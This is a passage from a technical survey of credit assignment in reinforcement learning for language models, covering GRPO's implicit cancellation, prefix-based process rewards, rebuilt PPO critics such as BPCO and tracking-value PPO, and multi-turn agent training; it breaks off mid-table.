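If cancellation matters, how software divides a batch into updates should matter too. Cheng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 128 prompts and made four updates, each on 256 answers. Standard software often scatters the answers to one prompt across these updates. One update may then raise the probability of wording that the right answers share with the wrong ones, and a later update may lower it. Because the model has changed in between, the two effects no longer cancel exactly.

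The team tried two changes. One keeps all the answers to a prompt in the same update. The other waits until there are enough right and wrong answers to form a balanced batch, and discards the surplus. Average accuracy on six maths tests, in per cent, was:

| Model | Standard GRPO | Answers kept together | Balanced rewards | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
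| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain, 7.2 points, was on the model whose standard run collapsed. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 1.7 points, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell slightly.

These gains can be explained without hidden credit assignment. A group's advantages add up to zero only if the whole group is in the same update, so keeping it together reduces noise whether or not hidden credit assignment happens. The team also left out DAPO's filter for groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because of the extra computation it requires. Balanced batches may have partly compensated for its absence. Even so, keeping a prompt's answers together takes almost no extra computation, and the results are a good reason to do it.

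### Shared openings as scored steps

When several answers begin with the same tokens, a similar cancellation is exact, rather than approximate as it is between words in different places. Suppose the model gives eight answers to the two-plan problem. Four open with the good plan, word for word, and three of those are right. The other four open with the bad plan, and one is right. The group average is 0.5, so the tokens of the good plan get weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Their gradients are identical because the text before them is identical. The update is therefore the same as if all four had a weight of +0.25, which is the plan's success rate of 75% minus the group average. This is close to the true advantage of +0.3.

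In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove the general version. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer. Sullivan and Koller treat each stretch of shared text as a step and score it by the average result of the answers that contain it. Training on these step scores gives exactly the same loss as GRPO with one score per answer.

The proof assumes DAPO's averaging over tokens and a single update per batch. If each answer's loss were instead divided by its length, as in the original GRPO, a shared opening would count more in short answers than in long ones, and the weights would no longer average correctly. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that uneven weighting within groups biases the gradient on shared opening tokens.

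The theorem is an identity, so it adds no information to the scores. Its relevance to real training depends on how much text the answers share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six answers per prompt and found a non-trivial step structure in 99.8% of 6,700 groups. This criterion is easy to meet, because two answers need only share an opening one token longer than the one all six share. But the shared portion grew considerably as training converged. Once an answer has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens get only its own score.

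Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the hidden step scores. In their example, an answer that scores 1 shares its first three tokens with two answers that score 0. These three answers average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes the opening of the best answer less likely. This helps the average score, since the model currently does badly after that opening, but it can keep the model from exploiting a good answer it has already found. In one setting of a small synthetic task designed to provoke this, GRPO never chose the best path in the last 50 steps, although it had found that path earlier.

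Their fix divides each token's loss by the number of answers that share the text up to and including that token. They call this λ-GRPO, which is also the name of the unrelated method that learns token weights. In the same setting, it chose the best path 75% of the time. On maths, with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, it beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons.

The division makes the method biased. Suppose the model follows the good plan with "So" 90% of the time and "Thus" 10% of the time. GRPO's updates to the two words cancel because "So" occurs nine times as often. If each distinct continuation counts only once, the updates no longer cancel, and "Thus" gains probability although it doesn't help. A biased method can still learn faster than an unbiased one, and this fix may work because it favours rarer continuations of promising openings, which encourages exploration.

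### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, look for the missing credit inside the network. In a transformer, the attention mechanism lets each position draw on the internal states at earlier positions. When the software computes gradients, the loss at a late token therefore also produces a gradient at earlier states. Let $h_t$ be the state at position $t$ and $J$ the dependence of $h_{t+1}$ on $h_t$ through attention. The backward signal is

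$$\hat\lambda_t = \hat A_t\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\partial h_t} + J^{\top}\hat\lambda_{t+1}.$$

They hypothesise that this signal approximates the value gradient, the direction in which a small change to the internal state would most increase the expected reward. If so, training without a critic would still use information about value.

They prove that the backward signal equals the value gradient on average in an idealised model, where every generation step is differentiable and the randomness comes from added noise that doesn't depend on the parameters. In real text generation, gradients can't pass directly through the sampled tokens. They bound the resulting error at each step by $C\sqrt{H_t/\log|V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound is about $0.07\,C$ when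 the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and $0.25\,C$ when the two are equally likely. The bound is therefore loosest at real decisions, such as the choice of plan, and the errors add up along the answer.

The argument also does not easily explain credit within a single answer. Before clipping, GRPO's gradient for one answer is the answer's advantage times the supervised fine-tuning gradient on the same text. Attention spreads this signal over earlier states in both cases, and neither gradient contains information about which token caused the success. That information has to come from comparing answers.

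Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, and trained each to copy a label from its prompt. They gave each checkpoint a score based on the strength of the value signal and how much reward remained to be gained. The score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from training. Combined with performance before training, it had a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward.

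This may help to choose a checkpoint, but it hardly tests credit assignment over time, because the answer is a single token. The reward is the probability that the model gives to the right label, which provides a gradient that a verifier's 0 or 1 does not. The team describes the setup as "partially toy-like". The hypothesis is compatible with cancellation, since it concerns the computation within an answer, while cancellation concerns the sum over a batch. But so far it has much weaker support than cancellation as an explanation of how models learn from long answers.

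### Low-rank gradients

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) give the most pessimistic account in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a workshop paper from the bank Capital One. They describe the shared advantage as a fundamental failure of credit assignment and report that GRPO's gradients collapse into about two directions.

For one final reward and no discount, their theorem only restates that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The tokens may still change by different amounts, and a batch may still contain information that distinguishes them, because the theorem covers only the advantage that multiplies each gradient. Cheng and colleagues and Sullivan and Koller describe what remains after the gradients are added together.

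For the experiment, Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight answers. At regular intervals, they stacked the answers' gradient contributions as rows of a matrix and computed its effective rank from the singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

It was about 2 for every group size.

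A matrix with two rows can't have a rank above 2, and even eight rows are few. Uneven results lower the effective rank further. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as each of the others. The effective rank is then only 3.5, even if the eight gradients are equally large and completely unrelated. Mishra and colleagues hypothesise that the rest of the reduction comes from similarities between answers to the same prompt. Larger groups still learned faster in their runs, so the extra answers were useful despite the low rank.

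Similar gradients are also necessary for cancellation. Cheng and colleagues treat the overlap between answers as a way to remove shared wording and reduce noise. Both papers agree that the overlap exists, but neither tests whether a higher rank would improve learning.

Mishra and colleagues also derive a bias that grows as a multi-stage task proceeds. The bias is the sum of the rewards already received and the difference between the current value and the prompt's value. Both terms depend only on what happened before the current action, so they add noise to the gradient without changing its expected value.

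### How much a single score costs in principle

A different algorithm might need fewer samples to learn from the same scores. Several theoretical papers therefore compare outcome supervision, which gives one score for a whole run, with process supervision, which gives a reward at every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that when the data covers enough of the relevant situations, there is no inherent statistical gap between the two, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

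*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that learning from a fixed dataset with only whole-trajectory scores is harder by one extra factor of the number of steps. If every token counts as a step, that factor is 10,000 for a 10,000-token answer.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that, under similar conditions, a learner that gathers its own data needs more samples when it learns from outcomes, by a factor of about the number of steps. But the paper constructs a class of two-step problems in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards. None of these results is about GRPO. They show that a final score often contains enough information to learn from, but an algorithm that gives every token the same advantage may still learn from it slowly.

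## Estimating the value of a partial answer: branching samples and rebuilt critics

A token's true advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success. If a trainer could estimate that chance for a partial answer, each token could have its own advantage, even with a single undiscounted reward at the end. The trainer can have the model finish the partial answer several times and count the successes, or it can train a critic to predict the result. Sampling is reliable but takes a lot of compute. A critic needs less compute for each partial answer, but ordinary critics predict poorly, and in 2026 several teams set out to rebuild them.

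### Restarting from the middle

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with extra samples. The trainer cuts a finished answer between reasoning steps, and the model writes several new continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that the verifier accepts estimates the value at that point. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a step and two of eight succeed from just after it, the step's estimated advantage is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$.

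These estimates are unbiased because the continuations come from the same policy that is being evaluated. The trainer can therefore credit each step with only the change in estimated success rate across that step, as GAE does at $\lambda = 0$, without a critic's bias. But the estimates are noisy when there are few samples. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.18 for one estimate and 0.25 for the difference between two.

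For an answer of ten equal steps, eight continuations from each of the nine cuts add up to 36 times the answer's length. Kazemnejad and colleagues still reported better results than PPO on MATH and GSM8K, with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less training time. But solutions to those problems are short, and for a 10,000-token answer the same scheme would generate 360,000 extra tokens.

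They also used sampled values to check PPO's critics, which barely beat random guessing at comparing alternative next steps. Wang and colleagues made a similar check on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At each of five points in training, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts and estimated the value at nine places in every answer from 128 continuations. This took about 5.9 million continuations for PPO and their own method together. PPO's critic correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, the model wrote a correct equation, then falsely claimed that the equation had only one solution. The sampled chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

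### Branches that a group already contains

When several answers to a prompt begin with the same words, they already form a tree, and the trainer can estimate the value of a shared opening without generating anything more. Tran and colleagues do this in a method called TEMPO. The value $\hat V(s)$ of a prefix is the average reward of the answers in the group that begin with it, and each token's advantage is

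$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar R + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)}{\sigma_R}.$$

The first difference is GRPO's. The second is zero unless answers diverge at that token.

In the earlier example, four of the eight answers have a good plan (three are right) and four have a bad plan (one is right). The advantages given here omit the division by $\sigma_R$. The token that begins the good plan raises $\hat V$ from 0.5 to 0.75, so its advantage is 0.75 in a right answer and −0.25 in the wrong one, compared with 0.5 and −0.5 under GRPO. The token where the wrong answer diverges from the three right answers with the same plan lowers $\hat V$ from 0.75 to 0, so its advantage is −1.25. That token may be the start of the mistake, or it may be only a different choice of word long before the mistake.

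Summed over the group, GRPO's advantages for the first token of the good plan come to +1, and the four corrections of +0.25 add another +1. In general, at the first update and with equal weight on every token, the corrections at a branching point add up to what GRPO would give there if its baseline were the average of only the answers that reach that point. TEMPO therefore puts up to about twice as much weight as GRPO on branching points that many answers in the group reach, which are mostly early ones. Once an answer has diverged from all the others, its tokens get GRPO's advantage unchanged.

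Giving early decisions extra weight can help, even though the update is then no longer the exact gradient of the success rate. Tran and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with six answers per prompt. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 91.0% on MATH with TEMPO, 87.6% with GRPO and 87.4% with PPO. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 79.2%, 76.1% and 72.0%, respectively. On the same hardware, TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA.

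The size of the gain is less certain. On MATH, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 points higher than with GRPO in the main comparison, but only 0.5 to 2 points higher when the team varied the group size from three to nine. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, and the shared opening is likely to be a smaller part of longer answers.

Other methods create branches on purpose. As Tran and colleagues describe them, TreeRL branches at tokens where the model is uncertain and passes the final rewards back through the tree, TreeRPO compares sibling steps sampled from the same point, and TreePO reuses the computation for shared openings. This reuse can save computation. Four 500-token openings with two 500-token endings each take 6,000 tokens to generate, while eight separate answers of the same length take 8,000. However, the eight answers in the tree are less varied because they share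 four openings.

### Token credit from quantities the trainer already has

GRPO-λ (not either of the methods called λ-GRPO) is an attempt to vary GRPO's credit by token without a critic. The simplest way to bring GAE's $\lambda$ into GRPO is to use the group average as the prediction at every prefix. All the residuals except the last are then zero, and GAE gives

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t}(R - \bar R).$$

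GRPO-λ likewise gives later tokens larger updates. Such weights depend only on a token's position, so a decisive step and a comma at the same distance from the end of an answer get the same credit. The method varies the size of the update without estimating which tokens helped.

A more ambitious approach comes from Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*. They start from the objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For the policy that maximises it, every token before the last satisfies

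$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t) = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The change in value that a critic would have to learn is already present in the two models' probabilities. VIMPO uses the left-hand side, computed with the current policy, as the token's advantage in a PPO-style update. A second loss brings in the verifier's score by pushing the sum $S$ of these quantities over an answer towards $R - \bar R$.

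The identity holds only for the optimal policy. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every token's advantage is zero. The second loss changes this, but its gradient weights every token in an answer by the same number, proportional to $R - \bar R - S$. So the verifier's score still enters as one number per answer, and the token advantages mostly reinforce whatever changes training has already made. On four maths tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, VIMPO averaged 39.5% and GRPO 37.4%. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2% after 200 steps. Each result comes from a single run, and they didn't compare VIMPO with a tuned PPO.

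### Rebuilding the critic one change at a time

Qi and colleagues developed Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) in August 2026 by repairing a standard PPO recipe in stages. They used the small test described earlier, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on 1,460 problems it can already solve, so a sound recipe should bring the training reward close to 100%. They also tracked the model's accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 answers per problem, to see whether it was merely fitting the training problems.

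With the clipping rule fixed, training was still unstable at $\lambda = 0.99$, and the team kept that value as a stress test for the critic.

They then restricted the critic's predictions. Its last layer can output any number, although the expected value of a 0-or-1 reward must lie between 0 and 1, and in the unstable run it often predicted values outside that range. BPCO passes the output $z$ through

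$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big),$$

which keeps every prediction inside the known range of rewards. This made training stable, and the reward approached one.

Qi and colleagues next trained the critic on the final reward itself, as VC-PPO does, while keeping $\lambda = 0.99$ for the policy. The reward rose faster and more steadily. They also found that explained variance, a common diagnostic, had been misleading. It measures how much of the variation in the target the critic predicts, with 1 as a perfect score. Under the old target, it quickly came close to 1 even while the policy was unstable, because that target consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions.

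They also stopped normalising advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. When the policy gets nearly everything right, advantages and updates should both shrink, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.02 multiplies the advantages, including any errors in them, by 50. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage negative. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and AIME accuracy held up better.

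The last part of the recipe was the length-adaptive $\lambda$ from *VAPO*. A fixed value of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but AIME accuracy dropped after an early peak. Training with $\lambda = 1$ avoided this drop but was slower. The adaptive rule with $\alpha = 0.4$ was between the two in speed and avoided most of the drop.

In larger tests, all methods used the same clipping rule and total number of answers per step. Dr. GRPO, the group baseline, sampled 16 answers per prompt, while the critic methods sampled one answer per prompt from 16 times as many prompts. The other critic also had separate lambdas and the length-adaptive rule, so BPCO differed from it only in bounding predictions and keeping raw advantages.

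BPCO trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model better than either alternative on 40,300 maths problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. It also beat Dr. GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture of experts and roughly matched it on the base version of that model. On open-ended prompts, where a judge model scored answers against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but the group baseline eventually caught up. Removing one change at a time in the 1.5-billion-parameter test showed that the bound clearly mattered, while keeping raw advantages made only a modest difference.

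### Showing the critic the answer

The critic is discarded after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues develop this idea in *LE CRITIQUE*, and Qi and colleagues tested it independently. For example, a critic scoring a half-finished sudoku has to work out whether the numbers so far can lead to a solution, but if it is given the solved grid, it only has to compare those numbers with the solution.

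The extra information $z$ must not break the baseline identity. It is enough that, given the text so far, $z$ is independent of the next token:

$$z_t \perp y_t \mid s_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t, z_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = 0 .$$

A reference answer passes this test because it was fixed before the model began to write. Other answers to the same prompt and their scores also pass, as in RLOO. Anything later in the same answer fails: a critic given the answer's own final score, for example, could predict it perfectly, and the policy would learn nothing.

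A reference answer can make the true value of a prefix easier for a network of limited ability to compute, but it doesn't change that value, because the prompt already determines the answer. Venkatraman and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments, so the reference answer could help the policy only by reducing noise.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of task and compared final training rewards:

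| Task | Extra information for the critic | Answers per prompt | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | Correct answer | 8 | Informed critic, ordinary critic, group average |
| Program inputs and outputs | The other three answers and their scores | 4 | Informed critic, group average, ordinary critic |
| Sudoku over many turns | Solved grid | 4 | Informed critic, group average, ordinary critic |

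The informed critic also beat the ordinary one on the puzzles with a single answer per prompt. It explained more of the variation in rewards on every task. The gains were largest on sudoku, which also had the longest answers, up to 32,768 tokens. The result on programs may be more widely useful, because other answers to the prompt are available even when no one has written a reference solution.

In a small test by Qi and colleagues, giving the critic the reference answer made the policy learn faster but overfit sooner. On their larger set of maths problems, it improved AIME scores. Giving the critic full solutions helped a little, although only 7,300 of the problems had them. On open-ended prompts, showing the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

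Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a hedge against a bad critic. Their method, TETHER, mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other answers in the group:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, V(s_{i,t}).$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at zero. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the weight that would have best predicted the rewards, and a moving average of these fits supplies the weight for the next batch. Using the current batch's fit would make the baseline depend on the same rewards it is subtracted from. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on the puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on programs and did worse on sudoku.

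One side experiment suggests that many earlier comparisons of $\lambda$ were too coarse. On the reasoning puzzles, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888 significantly improved training with both critics, averaged over two runs. At that value, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still receives 40% of the final reward directly, whereas at 0.95 it receives practically none. A sweep that tries only 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would miss such values between 0.99 and 1.

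### A critic that adds up evidence

Wang and colleagues, whose check found PPO's critic guessing at the direction of change, responded in October 2026 with tracking-value PPO. A standard critic makes a separate prediction at every prefix, and nothing ties one prediction to the next. For a 0-or-1 reward, however, Bayes' rule links the true values. On the log-odds scale, $\operatorname{logit} V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$, each token adds a term:

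$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R = 0)} .$$

If a token is twice as common in answers that succeed as in those that fail, it doubles the odds of success, which raises a 50% chance to 67%. The new critic outputs one number per position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total to a probability. It needs no extra samples and trains on the same final scores as before, but with cross-entropy, a loss suited to predicting probabilities, instead of squared error.

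Changes to the critic alone produced large gains over ordinary PPO. With eight answers per prompt, average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 35.4% and 38.5%, respectively.

The explanation for these gains is less settled. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on answers from one fixed policy, the new design predicted the direction of change in value correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. That two-point improvement seems small next to a gain of seven or eight points in accuracy. However, the new critic's estimates of the value itself were clearly better at every position the team tested, and at $\lambda = 1$ a token's advantage is calculated from the value rather than its change.

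Part of the improvement probably comes from keeping predictions between 0 and 1, which a standard PPO critic doesn't do. With a bounded critic, $R - V$ is always positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. This could explain some of the gain Wang and colleagues report in how often the signs of advantages agreed with sampled estimates, which was 15 to 20 points higher than under PPO. They also tested a standard critic with bounded outputs and the new loss. It did better than ordinary PPO but worse than the full method, so the running total seems to help as well.

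### Training on single answers, and on the critic's own verdict

Single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO), from Hou and colleagues in 2026, uses a critic mainly so that it can train on one answer per prompt without waiting for the rest of a group to finish. The policy keeps changing while the critic learns, so the critic can fall behind. According to Qi and colleagues, SAO gives the critic additional updates and freezes its attention layers to help it keep up. It also uses length-adaptive $\lambda$.

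A critic that predicts success well enough could replace the verifier. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took a critic trained during 800 steps of ordinary PPO on maths, froze it, and used its prediction at the end of each answer as the reward. They used the same predictions as the baseline. They call this reward-free policy optimisation, although the critic had learned from about 560,000 answers marked by a verifier.

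The score failed when used directly. The critic scored longer answers lower than shorter ones to the same problem with the same result, and the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. The working version corrects the score for length and converts it to 0 or 1 with a threshold, both fitted on 512 marked answers. On those same answers, the converted score agreed with the verifier 93.4% of the time.

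After 300 further steps, one of three such runs averaged 41.1% on four tests, while PPO with the verifier averaged 41.8%. The similar scores are weaker evidence of equivalence than they seem, because both runs started from a model that had already scored 40.0%. The time savings are clearer, with each step taking 421 seconds instead of 582 because the critic was no longer trained.

The frozen critic could also score unfinished answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the answers in each batch were incomplete. The run still slightly outperformed PPO under the same limit, and used 264 GPU-hours instead of 327. At 1,024 tokens, almost no answers were complete, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

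Li and colleagues also measured how well the critic ranked partial answers. Given 256 tokens each of a right and a wrong answer drawn from across all problems, it scored the right one higher about 96% of the time. When both answers were to the same problem, it did little better than chance at first, but reached 60% at 1,024 tokens and 84% at 4,096. So early in an answer, the critic mostly recognised how hard the problem was, which a group average also measures. Some of its difficulty in ranking answers to the same problem may be unavoidable, since two sound openings can have the same chance of success.

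### Finer credit or less noise

At $\lambda = 1$, an accurate critic, a poor one and the average reward of the other answers all give the same expected gradient, so a better critic can help only by reducing noise. Some of that noise comes from events elsewhere in the answer, and only a prediction that changes along the text can remove it. The rest depends on the baseline at the prompt and the number of prompts in a batch, neither of which involves token-level credit.

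The number of prompts complicates BPCO's comparison with 16 answers per prompt. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show that a batch of $B$ answers, with $m$ to each prompt and a fixed baseline, has the gradient covariance

$$\frac{1}{B}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}} + m\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}\big).$$

The first term reflects differences between answers to one prompt, and the second reflects differences between prompts. If the between-prompt variance is 5% of the within-prompt variance, sampling 16 answers per prompt gives 71% more variance than sampling one answer per prompt. BPCO could therefore gain over Dr. GRPO without assigning credit to tokens any better. But Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed between groups of 4 and groups of 128, so this effect may be small in practice.

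Choi and colleagues also offer a method that improves the baseline but still gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A small linear model predicts the baseline for one answer from the policy's internal states on another answer to the same prompt. They report that, with equal compute on a mixture of six domains, the method does better with two answers per prompt than DAPO does with eight.

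Wang and colleagues' experiments come closer to isolating token-level credit. They include SPPO, whose critic predicts one value for a whole answer. With one answer per prompt, SPPO scored 37.3% and ordinary PPO 37.4% on the 8-billion-parameter model, so a standard critic's later predictions added nothing there. Tracking-value PPO scored 44.9%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, SPPO scored 55.4%, ordinary PPO 54.0% and tracking-value PPO 64.1%. This is the best evidence so far that accurate value predictions within an answer help, and that ordinary critics don't provide them.

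The recent comparisons between critics and group baselines on language models line up as follows, with accuracy or reward relative to the group baseline:

| Critic | Trained on | Model size | Answers per prompt, group and critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in TEMPO's tests | Maths, medicine | 1.7B, 4B | 6 and 6 | Behind on 10 of 12 tests |
| Ordinary, in tracking-value PPO's tests | Maths | 4B, 8B | 8 and 8 | 0.8 and 1.0 points behind |
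| Ordinary, in *LE CRITIQUE* | Puzzles, programs, sudoku | 4B | Equal, 4 or 8 | Ahead on one task, behind on two |
| Informed, in *LE CRITIQUE* | Puzzles, programs, sudoku | 4B | Equal, 4 or 8 | Ahead on all three |
| Tracking-value | Maths | 4B, 8B | 8 and 8 | 6.2 and 7.4 points ahead |
| BPCO | Maths | 1.5B, 30B | 16 and 1 | Ahead in two settings, level in one |

Ordinary critics mostly lose these comparisons and rebuilt ones mostly win, but the people who built each new critic also ran its comparison. *LE CRITIQUE* averages two runs on puzzles and three on the other tasks, and BPCO's paper does not report the number of repeated runs. Most of the models are small, and most of the tasks are maths.

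BPCO's tests and those in *LE CRITIQUE* equalise the number of answers but not the total computation, because they leave out what the critic uses. In *LE CRITIQUE*, the group baseline ran on two machines for the puzzles, three for programs and four for sudoku, and the critics needed two more each time. Those extra machines could instead have generated more answers for the group baseline. Critics therefore look most attractive where generating an answer is very slow or expensive, because training a critic then takes little time or money compared with generating another answer.

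## Tasks of many turns: where an episode ends and which turn gets credit

An agent is a language model that works in turns. At each turn it generates a completion containing an action, such as a web search or a shell command, and receives an observation, such as search results or a program's output. One final reward may cover a hundred of these completions. Training can still maximise the average undiscounted reward, but randomness now comes from the observations as well as the model's own sampling, and developers have to decide how much of the interaction one reward should cover.

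### What tools change

Let $H_k$ be the context at turn $k$ and $y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,L_k}$ the tokens that the model generates there. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The model's parameters appear only in the token probabilities, so the log-derivative step gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{k,j}\mid H_k, y_{k,<j})\Big].$$

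The software leaves observations out of the loss because the model didn't generate them. Every generated token, from the first turn to the last, gets the weight $R$.

In plain text generation, a token's advantage is the change in value from adding it to the text. With tools, the advantage is the average change over what the tool might return, as Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much, Then Where*. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success before a search. The search finds a useful page 70% of the time, which raises the chance to 80%. Otherwise, the chance falls to 20%. The average afterwards is 62%, so searching has an advantage of +0.12. But in any one episode, the change is +0.3 or −0.3, depending on what the search returned.

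Episodes also get much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO then gives a wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it.

In a task of many turns, the text doesn't capture the whole state, because two agents with identical transcripts may be working with different files or a changed website. To sample several continuations from the middle of an episode, as VinePPO does for maths, a trainer has to restore the environment as well as the text. Zhang constructs a case in which it is impossible to tell from a log of texts, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or harmed, because the action always matched a hidden fact.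 Training on fresh samples avoids this problem because the model samples its actions based only on the text in its context, so those actions can't depend on a fact that the text omits.

### Where an episode ends

The shortest episode is one turn, as in InstructGPT's training. Suppose that, for an ambiguous request, a labeller scores a direct guess 0.6 and a clarifying question 0.3, but the question leads to a final answer that scores 0.9. Training favours guessing if each turn earns only its own score, but favours asking if both the question and the final answer earn the final answer's score.

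For agents, the episode is usually the whole task. The software may process each turn separately, which can make it hard to see which turns the reward affects. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of PPO that both learn from the result of the whole task. The first copies the task's final reward to the last token of every completion and runs GAE within each completion. The second runs GAE through all the turns, skipping the observations. With one final reward and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, both give every token the advantage $R - V$. At lower $\lambda$, the final reward still contributes directly to every turn's advantages in the first version, while the advantages of early turns in the second depend mostly on the critic.

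The reward can also cover more text than the model sees at once. Chen and colleagues store each turn as a separate prompt and completion. Their agents for ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, may take 50 turns but see only two turns of history. The final reward still trains the first turn, even though the model can no longer see it by the fourth turn.

Some tasks outgrow the context window, so the software has to shorten or summarise the history before the agent can continue. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes training a search agent this way, mainly using REINFORCE with rewards for the final outcome. After each step, a context manager builds the next state from the old one, the model's reasoning and the tool's result, keeping important information and discarding unneeded documents. One episode could run past 50 steps with the context manager, whereas an agent without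 it could exceed its context limit within 10. In an early comparison, a model trained with context management took 30% more steps and performed better.

Editing the context doesn't change the policy gradient above, provided that $H_k$ is the edited text the model was given. If the model writes its own summary, the summary's tokens are actions too, and the final reward trains the model to keep what later work will need. If a fixed program deletes old text, the program is part of the environment, and the model can only adapt to it. A developer could also end the episode at each summary and score the segments separately, but training would then not reward the model for leaving useful notes unless each segment's score depended on the later work.

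### Comparing actions from the same state

A plain GRPO update gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a second comparison that requires no extra attempts. Its method, GiGPO, relies on the fact that agents in a small simulated environment often return to the same state, such as a web page or room, even though text prefixes almost never recur.

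The software searches a group of attempts at the same task for repeated states. For each visit to a state $\tilde s$, it records the action and the discounted return from that turn, $G_k = \sum_{l \ge k}\gamma^{\,l-k} r_l$. The action's advantage within the state is

$$A^S_k = \frac{G_k - \mathrm{mean}\{G \text{ over all visits to } \tilde s\}}{F}, \qquad A_k = A^E + \omega A^S_k,$$

where $A^E$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments, and $F$ is either the standard deviation or 1. If no state recurs, $A^S$ is zero and only the GRPO part remains.

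Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping task. One agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. Another agent goes to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, chosen here for illustration, and $F = 1$, the three actions on the results page compare as follows:

| Action | Return, $\gamma = 0.95$ | $A^S$ | $A^S$ if $\gamma = 1$ |
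|---|---|---|---|
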